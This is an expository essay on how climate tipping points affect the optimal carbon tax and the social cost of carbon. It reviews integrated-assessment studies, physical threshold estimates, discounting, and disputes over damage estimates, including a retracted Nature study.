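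Van der Ploeg's simple model provides enough figures to calculate the social cost of carbon by hand. If a trillion tonnes of carbon warms the planet by 1.8°C, a billion tonnes warms it by 0.0018°C. At 0.25 percent per degree, that raises the yearly hazard of tipping by 0.00045 percentage points. Suppose that tipping immediately cuts a yearly output of 80 trillion dollars by 10 percent, and that δ is 1.5 percent, η is 2 and growth is 2 percent, so that r − g is 3.5 percent. Adding the 0.25 percent yearly chance that the world would have tipped later anyway gives a discount rate of 3.75 percent. Tipping then costs about 213 trillion dollars, which is 8 trillion a year divided by 3.75 percent. Multiplying this by the increase in the hazard gives 96 cents per tonne of carbon for each year. Summed over all future years and discounted at the same rate, this comes to about 26 dollars per tonne.

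The discount rate enters this calculation twice, once for the years before the world tips and once for the losses afterwards. Raising δ to 3 percent halves the result to 13 dollars, and lowering η to 1 raises it to about 118. So the dispute over δ and η still matters when a model includes a tipping point.

### A carbon tax half as high again

Lontzek, Cai and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastic integrated assessment of climate tipping points*, put a hazard of this kind into the 2007 version of DICE. Their figure of 0.25 percent a year for each degree of warming since 2000 came from an earlier study that had asked climate experts about five possible events:

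- a reorganization of the Atlantic Ocean's circulation
- irreversible melting of the Greenland ice sheet
- the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet
- dieback of the Amazon rainforest
- stronger swings in El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific

The model contains a single tipping event, which could be any of these. Once it begins, the damage grows steadily for 50 years until world output is 10 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, then stays at that level. Lontzek and colleagues considered these assumptions conservative. In the model, the chance that the event has begun is about 2.5 percent by 2050, 13.5 percent by 2100 and 48 percent by 2200.

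Adding the tipping point raised the best carbon tax in 2005 from 36.7 to 55.6 dollars per tonne of carbon, or from about 10 to 15 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide. Possible damage that would probably not begin for more than a century therefore increased the initial tax by about half.

This is a demanding test of the sequencing objection because almost every other assumption in the model supports leaving the cost to descendants. The planner discounts as Nordhaus does. The loss is in output, so money can make up for it. Descendants are also far richer than people today even if the world tips, since an economy that grows by 2 percent a year makes up a 10 percent loss in a little over five years. The argument for waiting needs three conditions, and only the last one fails, because nobody can buy the remedy after the world has tipped.

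The extra tax also delays the expected date of tipping by only 20 years, from 2214 to 2234. Across the cases Lontzek and colleagues tried, each extra dollar on the price of a tonne of carbon went with about one more year of delay. The planner uses the tax to postpone the loss, and accepts that it may well still happen.

### Why the extra tax grows slowly

Adding tipping to DICE raises the carbon tax but slows its percentage growth. Without tipping, the tax rises by 1.68 percent a year and reaches 173 dollars per tonne of carbon in 2100. This is Nordhaus's policy ramp expressed as a price. The extra tax for tipping rises by only 0.81 percent a year, from 19 dollars in 2005 to about 41 in 2100, so it starts at half of the ordinary tax and ends at less than a quarter.

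Lontzek and colleagues explain the slow growth by comparing emissions cuts with other investments. A new factory raises expected future output. Cutting emissions does too, and it also makes the worst outcomes less likely. People who dislike risk will pay extra for that, just as they buy house insurance even though the premiums exceed the average payout. A planner should therefore accept a lower return on emissions cuts than on factories, which amounts to discounting the damage from tipping at less than the market rate. This resembles Weitzman's insurance argument, except that the loss is moderate rather than ruinous.

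Putting a low discount rate like Stern's directly into the model also produces a tax path this flat. Lontzek and colleagues conclude that a "pure market-based approach" can justify strict climate policy without any moral judgement about the wellbeing of future generations. If they are right, someone can accept all of Nordhaus's assumptions about preferences and still have to treat damage from tipping much as Stern would.

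The higher tax is better supported than the low discount rate inferred from the tax's growth. Risk aversion has little effect when the loss is only 10 percent. With risk aversion (η) set at 2, a one in ten chance of losing 10 percent of consumption is as bad as losing 1.1 percent for certain, compared with an average loss of 1 percent. Risk aversion therefore adds about a tenth to the average loss, which seems too little to halve the tax's growth rate.

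The shapes of the two curves probably explain part of the difference. Ordinary damage in DICE rises with the square of temperature, so each further degree does more harm than the last, while the hazard rises by the same amount with each degree. The ordinary tax would therefore tend to climb faster than the extra tax at any discount rate. Lontzek and colleagues also tried removing the tipping point and making damage rise with the fourth or sixth power of temperature, as other economists had done to imitate a threshold. The added tax then grew faster than the ordinary one. They took this as evidence that a steep damage curve cannot substitute for a tipping point. That seems right, but the faster growth is also what one would expect if the growth of the tax depends largely on the shape of the curve.

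### When the damage arrives slowly

The hand calculation assumed the loss arrives all at once, as most earlier models did. Lontzek and colleagues tried transition times of 5, 50, 100 and 500 years, final losses of 2.5 to 20 percent of output, and a higher hazard of 0.45 percent per degree. Doubling the final loss roughly doubled the extra tax. For a rapid event with a large loss, the total tax more than tripled. Longer transitions lowered the extra tax considerably, so models that assume an instant loss overestimate the carbon price.

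The size of this effect depends on how one discounts. If the loss builds up in a straight line over N years, and x stands for r − g, the extra tax is smaller than with an instant loss by the factor

(1 − e^(−xN)) / (xN)

The table gives this factor for an r − g of 3.5 percent, as in the hand calculation, and for Stern's 0.1 percent.

| Transition time | Share of the extra tax that remains, r − g = 3.5% | Share that remains, r − g = 0.1% |
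|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 92% | nearly 100% |
| 50 years | 47% | 98% |
| 100 years | 28% | 95% |
| 500 years | 6% | 79% |

The point of commitment is the same in every row, but with discounting like Nordhaus's, a loss spread over five centuries adds only a sixteenth as much to today's tax as the same loss arriving at once. The argument from growth discounting had little force against the deadline itself, but it regains most of its force when the transition is slow. With discounting like Stern's, the transition time hardly matters.

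In the model, the final loss is the same however long it takes to arrive, so a slower transition lowers the tax only because of discounting. A slow transition could also give people time to adapt, for instance by moving cities away from a rising sea. If they used that time well, the right tax would be lower still.

### A threshold that people can learn about

Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, also built on DICE but came to the opposite conclusion about how the extra tax changes over time. In their model the threshold is a fixed temperature that nobody knows. It is equally likely to lie anywhere between the highest temperature so far and an upper limit, which in their main case is 4.27°C above the level of 1900. As in Tsur and Zemel's work, any temperature that the world has already reached without tipping is safe. If the temperature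 is T this year and will be T* next year, the chance of crossing the threshold in between is

h = (T* − T) / (4.27 − T)

At 1°C of warming, another tenth of a degree carries a 3 percent risk of crossing the threshold. At 3°C the risk is 8 percent, because the threshold must lie in the smaller range of temperatures that remains. If warming stops, the risk drops to zero, whereas in the model of Lontzek and colleagues it continues for as long as the world stays warm.

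Crossing the threshold reduces output only indirectly, by changing the climate. In one version it raises climate sensitivity from 3°C to as much as 6°C, for example because thawing ground releases methane. In the other it weakens the forests, soils and oceans that absorb carbon dioxide, which slows its removal from the air by up to 75 percent. At their strongest, these changes raise the best tax in 2015 from about 10 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide to 13.50 dollars in the first version and 14 dollars in the second.

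Lemoine and Traeger's *Watch Your Step* (2014), the published version, reports that tipping raises the carbon tax "more strongly over time". Relative to the tax without tipping, the increase is largest shortly after 2100 for a tipping point that raises climate sensitivity, and shortly after 2050 for one that weakens carbon absorption. Here the threat of tipping makes the tax rise more steeply, so it supports a tax that starts low and rises, as Nordhaus proposed, but at a higher level.

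The disagreement comes mainly from different assumptions about what people can still do after tipping. If climate sensitivity jumps while there is little carbon dioxide in the air, a government can avoid most of the extra warming by cutting emissions sharply, but once there is a lot, even sharp cuts cannot lower the amount quickly. The loss from tipping, V₀ − V₁, therefore grows as carbon builds up, and so does the tax worth paying to avoid it. Lontzek and colleagues instead assume that tipping costs the same share of output whenever it happens and that no later policy can reduce the loss. In the version with weaker absorption, early tipping is already expensive because carbon can flow out of the land and oceans whatever people emit. The effect on the tax is spread more evenly over time in that version, which is consistent with this explanation.

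A small part of the difference comes from how the two groups report their results. Lemoine and Traeger report the tax in a world that has not yet tipped. Lontzek and colleagues average over 10,000 simulated futures, including those that have already tipped, where there is nothing left to prevent. If the extra tax is zero in the 13.5 percent of futures that have tipped by 2100, it grows by just under 1 percent a year in the others, which is still far below 1.68 percent.

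Wiskich (2019), in *The optimal carbon tax with a tipping climate and peak temperature*, solved a similar model with and without learning and found that learning slows the growth of the tax, even though the risk of each further tenth of a degree rises as the world warms safely. People who cannot tell whether the world has tipped must treat it as more and more likely as temperatures rise, whereas people who can tell are reassured each year that it has not.

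Lontzek and colleagues call a sudden jump in climate sensitivity scientifically questionable. Lemoine and Traeger describe their tipping points as extreme cases and note that climate science offers no clear guidance on how to model them. It is therefore useful that *Tipping the Climate Dominoes* (Lemoine and Traeger 2014) compares several kinds in one model. They first removed the allowance for catastrophes that Nordhaus had built into DICE's damage formula, which left a tax of 5.70 dollars in 2015, and then added the tipping points.

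| Possible tipping points | Best tax in 2015, per tonne of carbon dioxide |
|---|---|
| None | $5.70 |
| Weaker absorption of carbon | $6.80 |
| Higher climate sensitivity | $7.20 |
| Steeper economic damage | $8.10 |
| All three | about $11 |

Tipping that acts directly on the economy raises the early tax most, because the other kinds have to warm the planet before they do harm. Similarly, in the other model, a loss has less effect on today's policy when the transition takes longer.

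### Saving up for the disaster

A carbon tax makes tipping less likely. People can also prepare for tipping by getting richer, which is close to what advocates of waiting recommend. Van der Ploeg and Aart de Zeeuw, an economist at Tilburg University, used a Ramsey growth model to work out how much extra saving this requires.

In such a model, people save more when the return on capital is higher. The risk of tipping adds a term to that return:

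θ = h · [U′(C₁) / U′(C₀) − 1]

Here C₀ is consumption just before tipping, C₁ is consumption just after, and θ is what van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw call the precautionary return. If consumption drops, a dollar is worth more afterwards, so a dollar saved in advance does extra good. With η at 2, a hazard of 2 percent a year and a 20 percent drop in consumption, a dollar is worth 1.56 times as much after tipping as before, and θ is about 1.1 percent a year.

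In their simulations, tipping permanently makes the economy 20 percent less productive. They assume a hazard of 2.5 percent a year at today's level of carbon and 6.7 percent if that level doubles, about ten times the hazard that Lontzek and colleagues use. If temperature rose by 3°C over 50 years, the chance of tipping in that time would be 91 percent. Because the assumed hazards are so high, the pattern of the results is more informative than the amounts. The table shows where the economy settles if it has not yet tipped.

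| How the hazard behaves | Capital (trillion dollars) | Carbon in the air (billion tonnes) | Precautionary return | Carbon tax (per tonne of carbon dioxide) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner ignores it | 392 | 1,731 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant | 472 | 1,838 | 0.76% | 0 |
| Rises in proportion to added carbon | 530 | 1,623 | 1.24% | $22 |
| Rises with the square of added carbon | 486 | 1,281 | 0.99% | $57 |

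When emissions don't affect the hazard, saving is the only defence, and the planner builds up 20 percent more capital. The bigger economy burns more fossil fuel, which puts more carbon in the air. That is harmless in this case, but where carbon makes tipping more likely, saving to prepare for the disaster also makes it more likely. The planner then needs a carbon tax alongside the extra saving.

The third row shows how much wealth helps. A precautionary return of 1.24 percent and a hazard of 6.5 percent a year imply that consumption falls by only about 8 percent at the moment of tipping, because people can draw on the capital they have built up. But the extra capital eventually runs out, and consumption settles at 41 trillion dollars a year, compared with nearly 60 trillion before tipping. It would have settled at the same level without the extra saving, which only spreads the fall over many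 years.

Wealth protects people much better when they can rebuild what they lose. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw (2015), in *Climate Tipping and Economic Growth*, also considered a disaster that destroys a fifth of the world's capital but leaves productivity unchanged. In this version of the model, gradual damage alone justified a carbon tax of about 15 dollars. The risk of losing capital raised the tax only to 18.50 dollars, though it still justified considerable extra saving. The risk of a permanent 20 percent loss of productivity raised the tax to 71 dollars. Even with the same planner and the same discounting, the carbon tax depends heavily on whether money can repair the loss.

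Even then, extra saving isn't always right. If tipping would destroy everything of value, the precautionary return θ equals −h, and people should save less and consume more while they can. *Climate Tipping and Economic Growth* (van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw 2018), the final version of the study, found that the return also becomes negative if the damage takes long enough to arrive. Consumption can then rise at the moment of tipping, which makes a dollar worth less after tipping than before and removes the reason to save it as a precaution. A planner may therefore save less for descendants when the damage is slow, even though slow damage is also the easiest to leave for them to deal with.

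People can also invest in specific protection, such as sea walls and storm barriers. In van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's model, the amount of this protection is fixed from the moment of tipping, so a sea wall must be built beforehand to reduce the shock. More protection is worth having when there is more carbon in the air.

### Commitment without a known deadline

The earlier example of the sequencing objection had a known date after which nobody could buy the remedy. In these models, each year instead carries its own risk of tipping, and only people who act in or before that year can reduce it. People in 2100, however rich, cannot lower the chance that the world tipped in 2060. If it hasn't already tipped, they can pay to reduce the risk in later years.

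This gives a reason to act early but not to avoid the risk at any price. In Lemoine and Traeger's model, the threat of a large jump in climate sensitivity lowers the peak temperature under the best policy from 3.3 to 2.8°C. The threshold is assumed to be equally likely to lie anywhere between the 2005 temperature and 4.27°C, so the lower peak reduces the chance of ever crossing it from about 73 percent to 58 percent. Tipping is still more likely than not under the best policy. Lemoine and Traeger's *Tipping the Climate Dominoes* puts the cost of delaying the best policy until 2050 at 1.9 trillion dollars, about 2 percent of one year's world output, if governments follow a moderate policy in the meantime and respond well to any tipping. Someone who accepts DICE's other assumptions can therefore grant the sequencing objection and still think waiting a few decades is a fairly small mistake.

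Several of those assumptions favour waiting. In DICE, a government can cut emissions as fast as it likes in any year, so the model leaves out the cost of a late rush, which Ha-Duong and colleagues had measured. The models also assume one planner for the whole world, whose tax everyone pays, and they mostly assume that the planner notices tipping immediately. In Wiskich's model, the tax should be higher when people cannot tell whether they have crossed the threshold than when they can see that they haven't.

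The size of the loss is a guess, but most of the models assume that the planner knows it in advance. Cai and colleagues treated both the loss and economic growth as uncertain, and used evidence from financial markets on how much people pay to avoid risk. With uncertain growth alone, their social cost of carbon for 2005 was 61 dollars per tonne of carbon. Adding tipping raised it to 125 dollars, and to as much as 354 dollars under other assumptions about tipping that they considered plausible. These figures don't assume a catastrophe, so the argument for a high carbon price doesn't have to rely on the extreme outcomes over which Weitzman and Nordhaus disagreed. But the wide range also shows how much the result depends on inputs that nobody has observed.

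Cai and colleagues also point out that the cost of carbon could become so high within a few decades that people would want to remove carbon from the air. Developing the technology could take decades. A rich society that needs it in 2070 may therefore be able to use it only if someone began the research much earlier, when the average forecast did not seem to justify the expense. Even then, cooling the planet would not undo tipping that had already happened.

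## 2019 to 2026: how fast thresholds unfold and what they may cost

Economists building climate models in the 2010s had to guess how easily the climate would tip and how long the damage would take to arrive. Climate scientists have since made better estimates of both. The timing matters here because people have far less time to use their wealth against a collapse that takes ten years than against one that takes ten thousand.

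### Four systems

Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues (2022), in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*, reviewed evidence from past climates, observations and computer models, and listed 16 systems in which change would keep itself going beyond some level of warming. Global Tipping Points' *Earth System Tipping Point Risks*, part of the project's 2025 report, puts two of these thresholds lower. The table gives both sets of estimates for four systems, in degrees of warming above pre-industrial temperatures.

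| System | Threshold, 2022 (range) | Threshold, 2025 | Transition time, 2022 (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.5°C (1 to 2) | 1.2°C | 10 years |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4°C (1.4 to 8) | about 2°C | 50 years (15 to 300) |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C (1 to 3) | about 1.5°C | 2,000 years (500 to 13,000) |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C (0.8 to 3) | about 1.5°C | 10,000 years (1,000 to 15,000) |

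The year 2025 was about 1.43°C warmer than pre-industrial times, according to a scientific review described in Down To Earth's *Climate damage cost up to 4 times higher*. That is above the central estimate of the tipping threshold for coral reefs. Reefs went through their worst recorded bleaching between 2023 and 2025. They can regrow if enough coral survives nearby, but a species that has died out will not return when the water cools.

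The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm surface water north, where it cools, sinks and flows back at depth. The northward flow also brings salt, which makes the water denser and helps it sink. Rain and meltwater dilute the salt, so less water sinks and less salt arrives from the south. The circulation can therefore settle into either a strong state or a weak one, and it switched abruptly between them several times in the distant past. Once it is in the weak state, it may stay there even if the temperature returns to its earlier level.

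The circulation's threshold is the least certain of the four. Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated it at 4°C of warming, with low confidence. In most climate models the circulation only weakens gradually, but the models tend to make it too stable and leave out meltwater from Greenland. In three runs of one model, it collapsed at 1.4 to 1.9°C.

Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on ground below sea level. Where the ground slopes down towards the interior, a retreating glacier reaches thicker ice, which flows into the sea faster and causes further retreat. In 2008 scientists put the threshold for losing this ice at 3.5 to 5.5°C of warming, and estimates have fallen a long way since then.

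Greenland's ice melts faster as its surface sinks into warmer air. Evidence from past climates and models suggests that a full ice sheet forms only when the planet is no more than 0.3 to 0.5°C warmer than in pre-industrial times, although an existing one can survive more warmth. Cooling the planet to just below the melting threshold would therefore not bring back a lost ice sheet. In 2021 the IPCC found only limited evidence of irreversible loss below 3°C. In one detailed model, there was no threshold for total collapse, but some of the loss became permanent once enough ice had melted to raise the sea by 3.5 metres.

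### Why a brief overshoot may do no harm

For a slow system such as the Greenland ice sheet, the threshold is the temperature that would eventually destroy it if the warmth lasted. In the first decades above the threshold, the ice sheet's surface hardly sinks, so snowfall can still make up for the melting if the air cools. The loss becomes unavoidable later, when the surface is so low that people can no longer cool the air fast enough to stop it.

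A rough calculation shows the scale. Greenland's ice is about 1,700 metres thick on average, and air warms by roughly 0.6°C for every 100 metres of descent. If the ice takes 10,000 years to melt, its surface sinks about 17 metres in a century, into air about 0.1°C warmer. People who had overshot the threshold for a century would have to cool the local air by an extra 0.1°C to compensate. If the warming were strong enough to melt the ice in 1,000 years, the extra cooling would be about 1°C.

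Ten years above its threshold, by contrast, may be enough to kill a reef. Global Tipping Points concludes that fast systems limit how high temperatures can safely peak, while slow ones limit how long the overshoot can last and where temperatures must finally settle. It recommends bringing warming below 1.5°C before 2100 and below 1°C in the longer run.

This corrects the hazard-rate models, in which the loss becomes unavoidable in the year the world tips. For ice sheets, people may have decades or centuries after crossing the threshold before the loss becomes unavoidable, and they will probably get richer in that time. But the more slowly a loss unfolds, the less weight discounting gives it in a decision made when it begins. The next table compares how far each transition would get in 50 years with how much weight its loss keeps in that decision. It uses the best estimates of transition time,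 assumes steady change and applies the earlier formula for a loss that builds up gradually.

| System | Transition completed after 50 years | Weight compared with an instant loss, r − g = 3.5% | Weight, r − g = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coral reefs | all | 84% | nearly 100% |
| Atlantic circulation | all | 47% | 98% |
| West Antarctica | 2.5% | 1.4% | 43% |
| Greenland | 0.5% | 0.3% | 10% |

With discounting like Nordhaus's, the loss of an ice sheet counts for almost nothing, but descendants would have a long time to save it. The loss of the Atlantic circulation or the reefs counts for much more, and it may be too late to respond by the time anyone is sure that they have tipped. The sequencing objection is therefore strongest for these fast systems. Lontzek and colleagues' standard assumption of a 50-year transition suits the Atlantic circulation but is far too short for the ice sheets.

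A long transition can still leave little time to act, because parts of an ice sheet can reach a point of no return long before most of the ice has gone. In 2022, the place where West Antarctica's Thwaites Glacier lifts off the seabed and starts to float was about 30 kilometres from an underwater ridge and retreating towards it by about a kilometre a year. At that pace it would reach the ridge in about three decades. Armstrong McKay and colleagues report that the glacier's eventual collapse may already be inevitable, and that losing it might destabilize much of the ice sheet.

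The systems also affect one another. Meltwater from Greenland weakens the Atlantic circulation, so an overshoot too short to destroy the ice could still help tip the circulation. Global Tipping Points covers 20 such interactions, of which most make tipping more likely and 45 percent involve the Atlantic circulation.

### Whether later wealth could undo a crossing

Richer descendants could try to cool the planet by removing carbon dioxide from the air. Suppose warming peaks at 2.6°C, which Armstrong McKay and colleagues expected from the policies of 2022, and people then want to bring it down to 1°C. If removing carbon cools the planet as much as emitting it warmed it, van der Ploeg's figure of 1.8°C per trillion tonnes of carbon implies that they would have to remove roughly 3.3 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, on top of ending their own emissions. That is about 86 years of emissions at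 the 2025 rate.

At an assumed price of 100 dollars a tonne, this would cost about 330 trillion dollars, which may be affordable. If world output starts at 80 trillion dollars and grows by 2 percent a year, spreading the work over the following century would take about 1.3 percent of output. People who started later would be richer and would find it easier still. This is a good argument for leaving them part of the cost of damage that depends only on the current temperature, such as extra spending on air conditioning.

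But the cooling would take a century, which is too long to save a reef or the Atlantic circulation. The climate economist Gernot Wagner, in *Tipping Carbon* (2024), thinks carbon removal would be too slow even to stop the West Antarctic ice sheet from sliding into the sea once it has tipped. He thinks reflecting sunlight with particles in the upper atmosphere may be fast enough. Engineers might also protect glaciers directly, by keeping warm water away from them or holding up the floating ice with huge underwater dams. Wagner wants more research into both approaches, but warns that neither is guaranteed to work and that they are no excuse for cutting emissions more slowly.

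So wealth might buy a remedy after an ice sheet crosses its threshold, if someone has developed one by then and the ice loss has not gone too far. After a collapse, it can buy very little. Even if descendants cooled the planet enough for Greenland's ice to return, the ice would take thousands of years to build up, and no generation that had to deal with the rising sea would benefit.

People can still adapt to the loss. Wagner puts the potential sea-level rise from West Antarctica at up to 5 metres. Spread over 2,000 years, that is 2.5 millimetres a year, about half the present total rate. Over 500 years it would be 10 millimetres a year. Science Media Center Germany's *Was kostet der Klimawandel?* (2026) reports that faster change costs more, because people have to abandon buildings and equipment before they wear out. Most buildings would need replacing several times in 500 years anyway,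 so a rich society could move much of a city inland as it rebuilt. It would still lose the land, and Wagner mentions the 100 million people who live in the lowlands around the Bay of Bengal.

### An objection to the idea of tipping points

Some climate scientists and economists doubt that tipping points are the right thing to focus on. Malcolm Gladwell's *The Tipping Point* popularized the term for changes in which a small push has a large and rapid effect. In the climate, the effect may also be large, but it is often slow. Wagner repeats a concern from a paper he wrote with the climate scientist Bob Kopp and others that the consequences may fall "beyond the time horizon of socioeconomic relevance". People who hear about a tipping point may therefore expect a sudden disaster, or stop caring when they learn that it takes centuries.

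He also worries that planetary thresholds distract people from smaller, more immediate harm. Even without a tipping point, maize yields fall sharply on days above about 29°C, and one extra day above 32°C lowers annual payroll in the United States by 0.04 percent.

People can also commit their descendants to losses without crossing a threshold. According to the review that Down To Earth describes, continuing current policies until 2050 would lock in another 300 millimetres of sea-level rise by 2300. Continuing them until 2090 would lock in 800 millimetres, so each decade of delay between those dates adds about 125 millimetres. Cutting emissions in line with the Paris Agreement could avoid about 600 of the 800 millimetres. The sequencing objection applies here too, because richer people in 2150 could not cancel the rise that earlier emissions had locked in, at least not without cooling the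 planet. But the amount of rise that can still be prevented shrinks gradually, so a short delay does limited harm.

### What tipping points add to the cost of carbon

The most thorough attempt to price these risks is *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* (2021), by Dietz, Rising and colleagues, including Wagner. They started with 52 papers that had modelled the economic effects of tipping points, of which only 21 used a real physical mechanism rather than, say, an arbitrary cut in output. From those 21, they rebuilt models of eight tipping points and combined them in a single integrated assessment model covering 180 countries.

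They ran the model 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities, using a δ of 1 percent and an η of 1.5. The social cost of carbon averaged 52.03 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide without tipping points and 64.80 dollars with all eight, an increase of 24.5 percent.

| Tipping point | Change in the social cost of carbon |
|---|---|
| Methane from frozen deposits under the sea | +13.1% |
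| Carbon from thawing permafrost | +8.4% |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | +2.9% |
| Greenland ice sheet | +1.8% |
| Indian summer monsoon | +1.3% |
| Amazon rainforest | +0.1% |
| Atlantic circulation | −1.4% |
| Shrinking ice and snow cover | −1.7% |
| All eight | +24.5% |

Most of the increase comes from methane and permafrost, which cause damage by warming the planet further. Armstrong McKay and colleagues do not count undersea methane or the gradual thaw of permafrost as tipping points, because neither has a clear temperature beyond which it keeps itself going. The methane figure is also very uncertain. Methane alone adds between 4.1 and 49.2 percent, depending on how much escapes.

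The two ice sheets and the Atlantic circulation together add only 3.3 percent. So the 24.5 percent is mostly the cost of extra warming, rather than of crossing the irreversible thresholds that worry people most. Discounting explains some of this, because the ice sheets melt so slowly. Dietz and colleagues also note that their ice-sheet models predict less melting than the IPCC's do. Coral reefs are not among the eight tipping points, though the ocean study of January 2026 has since estimated the cost of damage to them.

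The model's omissions explain some of the rest. It counts the carbon that a dying Amazon would release but not the loss of the forest's species or rainfall.

A weaker Atlantic circulation lowers the social cost of carbon because it carries less heat to Europe. Northwestern Europe then warms less than it otherwise would, and in the model this benefits some of the world's largest economies. In the most extreme case that Dietz and colleagues tried, the circulation slows by two thirds and the social cost of carbon falls by 5.7 percent.

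This estimate is reasonable for temperature alone, but the model leaves out the effects on wind, rainfall and marine life. Armstrong McKay and colleagues expect a full collapse to cool parts of the region by 4 to 10°C, weaken the monsoons of Africa and Asia, and dry out the Sahel. Milder summers in Europe would not help farmers who lose the monsoon, so the minus sign is weak evidence that the world would be better off.

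### The average and the tail

The average increase is 24.5 percent, which is higher than both the median of 18.8 percent and the 75th percentile of 22.5 percent. A small number of bad outcomes pull up the average, as in Weitzman's insurance argument. In the worst 0.5 percent of runs, the increase is more than 132 percent.

Raising η to 2 makes this clearer. The average increase rises to 58.2 percent, while the median rises only to 22 percent, because a higher η also gives more weight to the runs in which people end up poor.

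When Dietz and colleagues varied all the uncertain assumptions together, including the discount rate, tipping points raised the social cost of carbon by an average of 42.8 percent. The middle 95 percent of results ranged from a slight decrease to an increase of 186 percent, and in about a tenth of runs the cost at least doubled. They think most of their figures are probably too low, because economists have not yet modelled every tipping point or all of its effects.

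### The dispute over 1.4 percent

In the same model, tipping points reduce world consumption by about 1 percent if the planet warms by 3°C and by about 1.4 percent if it warms by 6°C. In *Estimates of economic and environmental damages from tipping points cannot be reconciled* (2022), the economist Steve Keen, the climate scientist Timothy Lenton and their colleagues pointed out that the planet was last 6°C warmer about 40 million years ago. They found it inconceivable that destroying critical parts of the present climate would cost so little, and they rejected the idea that losing the Atlantic circulation could be good for the economy.

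Much of their letter attacks a formula for damage outside markets, such as harm to ecosystems and health. In the formula, damage rises with the square of warming and is fixed by a single point, a 2 percent loss at 2.5°C, so the loss reaches 100 percent only at 17.7°C. Keen and colleagues argued that the 2 percent came from environmental spending in the mid-1990s, when the world had warmed by only 0.5°C. Moving the point to 0.5°C multiplies the damage at every level of warming by 25, and the loss then reaches 100 percent at about 3.5°C.

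Dietz, Rising and colleagues replied in *Reply to Keen et al* (2022) that the 1.4 percent is only the damage that tipping points add at 6°C of warming, and that the other damage from that warming is much larger. They had used the disputed formula only as a check, and it changed the 24.5 percent to 26.9. The proposed correction also seemed to assume, falsely, that all American environmental spending in the 1990s went to climate change.

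The reply succeeds on all three points, but it doesn't show that 1.4 percent is a good estimate of the extra damage. Wagner later defended the figure by saying that civilization in their model collapses well before 6°C. That could explain why tipping points add little at 6°C, but not why they add only 1 percent at 3°C. The 3°C figure depends on which effects the model includes, and Keen and colleagues were right that the model omits important ones. Dietz and colleagues accept this and call their estimates a probable lower bound.

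The letter shows how much a damage formula can depend on one assumed point. The alternative it proposes depends on one just as much, so the letter doesn't provide a better number.

### Damage to growth itself

A more important assumption than any of these is whether warming reduces output only while it lasts or slows economic growth, for example by making people invest or learn less. Losses to growth accumulate, and if they are large enough, descendants will not be rich.

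Dietz and colleagues allow for both possibilities. Each year's damage applies to an income from the year before, which they calculate as

φ · (income without climate damage) + (1 − φ) · (actual income)

When φ is 1, the economy recovers fully each year before the next damage arrives, and when φ is 0, it never recovers, so every loss lowers the following year's starting point. The main results use a φ of 0.5.

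A simple case shows how sharply the two ends of the range differ. If warming takes 1 percent of income every year for a century, income at the end falls short of its undamaged level by

| φ | Shortfall after a century |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 0 | 63% |

A φ of 0.5 behaves much more like full recovery than like no recovery, because the economy makes up half of any remaining gap each year. This is probably why Dietz and colleagues found that changing φ made little difference over most of its range. At φ = 0, the social cost of carbon jumps to thousands of dollars, and tipping points raise it by 87 percent. Dietz and colleagues say in their reply that the latest evidence does not support φ = 0.

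Newer studies have tried to measure warming's lasting effect on output. Most earlier studies compared a country's output in hot and cool years. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, Bilal and Känzig (2024) instead used natural swings in global average temperature, which correlate with extreme weather much more closely than a single country's temperature does. They estimate that 1°C of warming reduces world output by over 20 percent in the long run. At 2 percent annual growth, making up a permanent loss of that size would take about a decade.

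EDHEC Climate Institute, a research centre at a French business school, considers this approach useful for testing whether country-level studies miss shocks that hit everyone at once or spread through supply chains. The approach reveals little about which places lose most, and it has far fewer independent observations because there is only one world temperature a year. An earlier version of Bilal and Känzig's paper put the loss at 12 percent per degree. The paper has since passed peer review at the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, but the size of the increase is a reason to treat the current estimate of 20 percent as provisional.

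The best-known estimate of this kind no longer stands. In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research projected in *Nature* that climate change would lower world income by 19 percent within 26 years, compared with a world without it. According to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken*, a network of central banks based its climate scenarios on this study.

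Retraction Watch (2025) reports that critics then found anomalies in the study's data for Uzbekistan. The study implied a loss of 62 percent of world output by 2100, about three times as much as similar earlier estimates. Removing Uzbekistan brought the result close to those estimates. Christof Schötz, a researcher at the Technical University of Munich and PIK, separately found that the study treated regions as more independent of each other than they were, which made the results look more certain. He argued that the results were not statistically significant when properly corrected.

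After correcting the data and methods, the authors arrived at 17 percent instead of 19, with a wider range of uncertainty. *Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) says that the authors will submit a new version for peer review. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision did not solve the problem he had raised. The retraction does not show that damage to growth is small, but neither figure should be used as evidence that it is large.

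### Would descendants still be richer?

All these losses are measured against a future without climate change, not against the present. Descendants could therefore be richer than people are now even if very high estimates of the losses are correct. In the table, income without climate change is assumed to grow by 2 percent a year from 2026 to 2100. The last column gives the growth rate below which people in 2100 would be poorer than people are now.

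| Estimate | Loss by 2100 | Income in 2100 compared with 2026 | Growth needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| High warming, local weather only | 11% | 3.9 times | 0.2% |
| High warming, with global temperature | 40% | 2.6 times | 0.7% |
| The retracted study | 62% | 1.6 times | 1.3% |

The estimates of 11 and 40 percent come from research in the review that Down To Earth describes. The research reached the higher figure by adding global average temperature to a model that already included local weather. Even with the 40 percent loss, the average person in 2100 would earn more than twice what the average person earns today. The discredited 62 percent loss would cancel out all growth only if the economy grew no faster than the 1.3 percent that Stern assumed.

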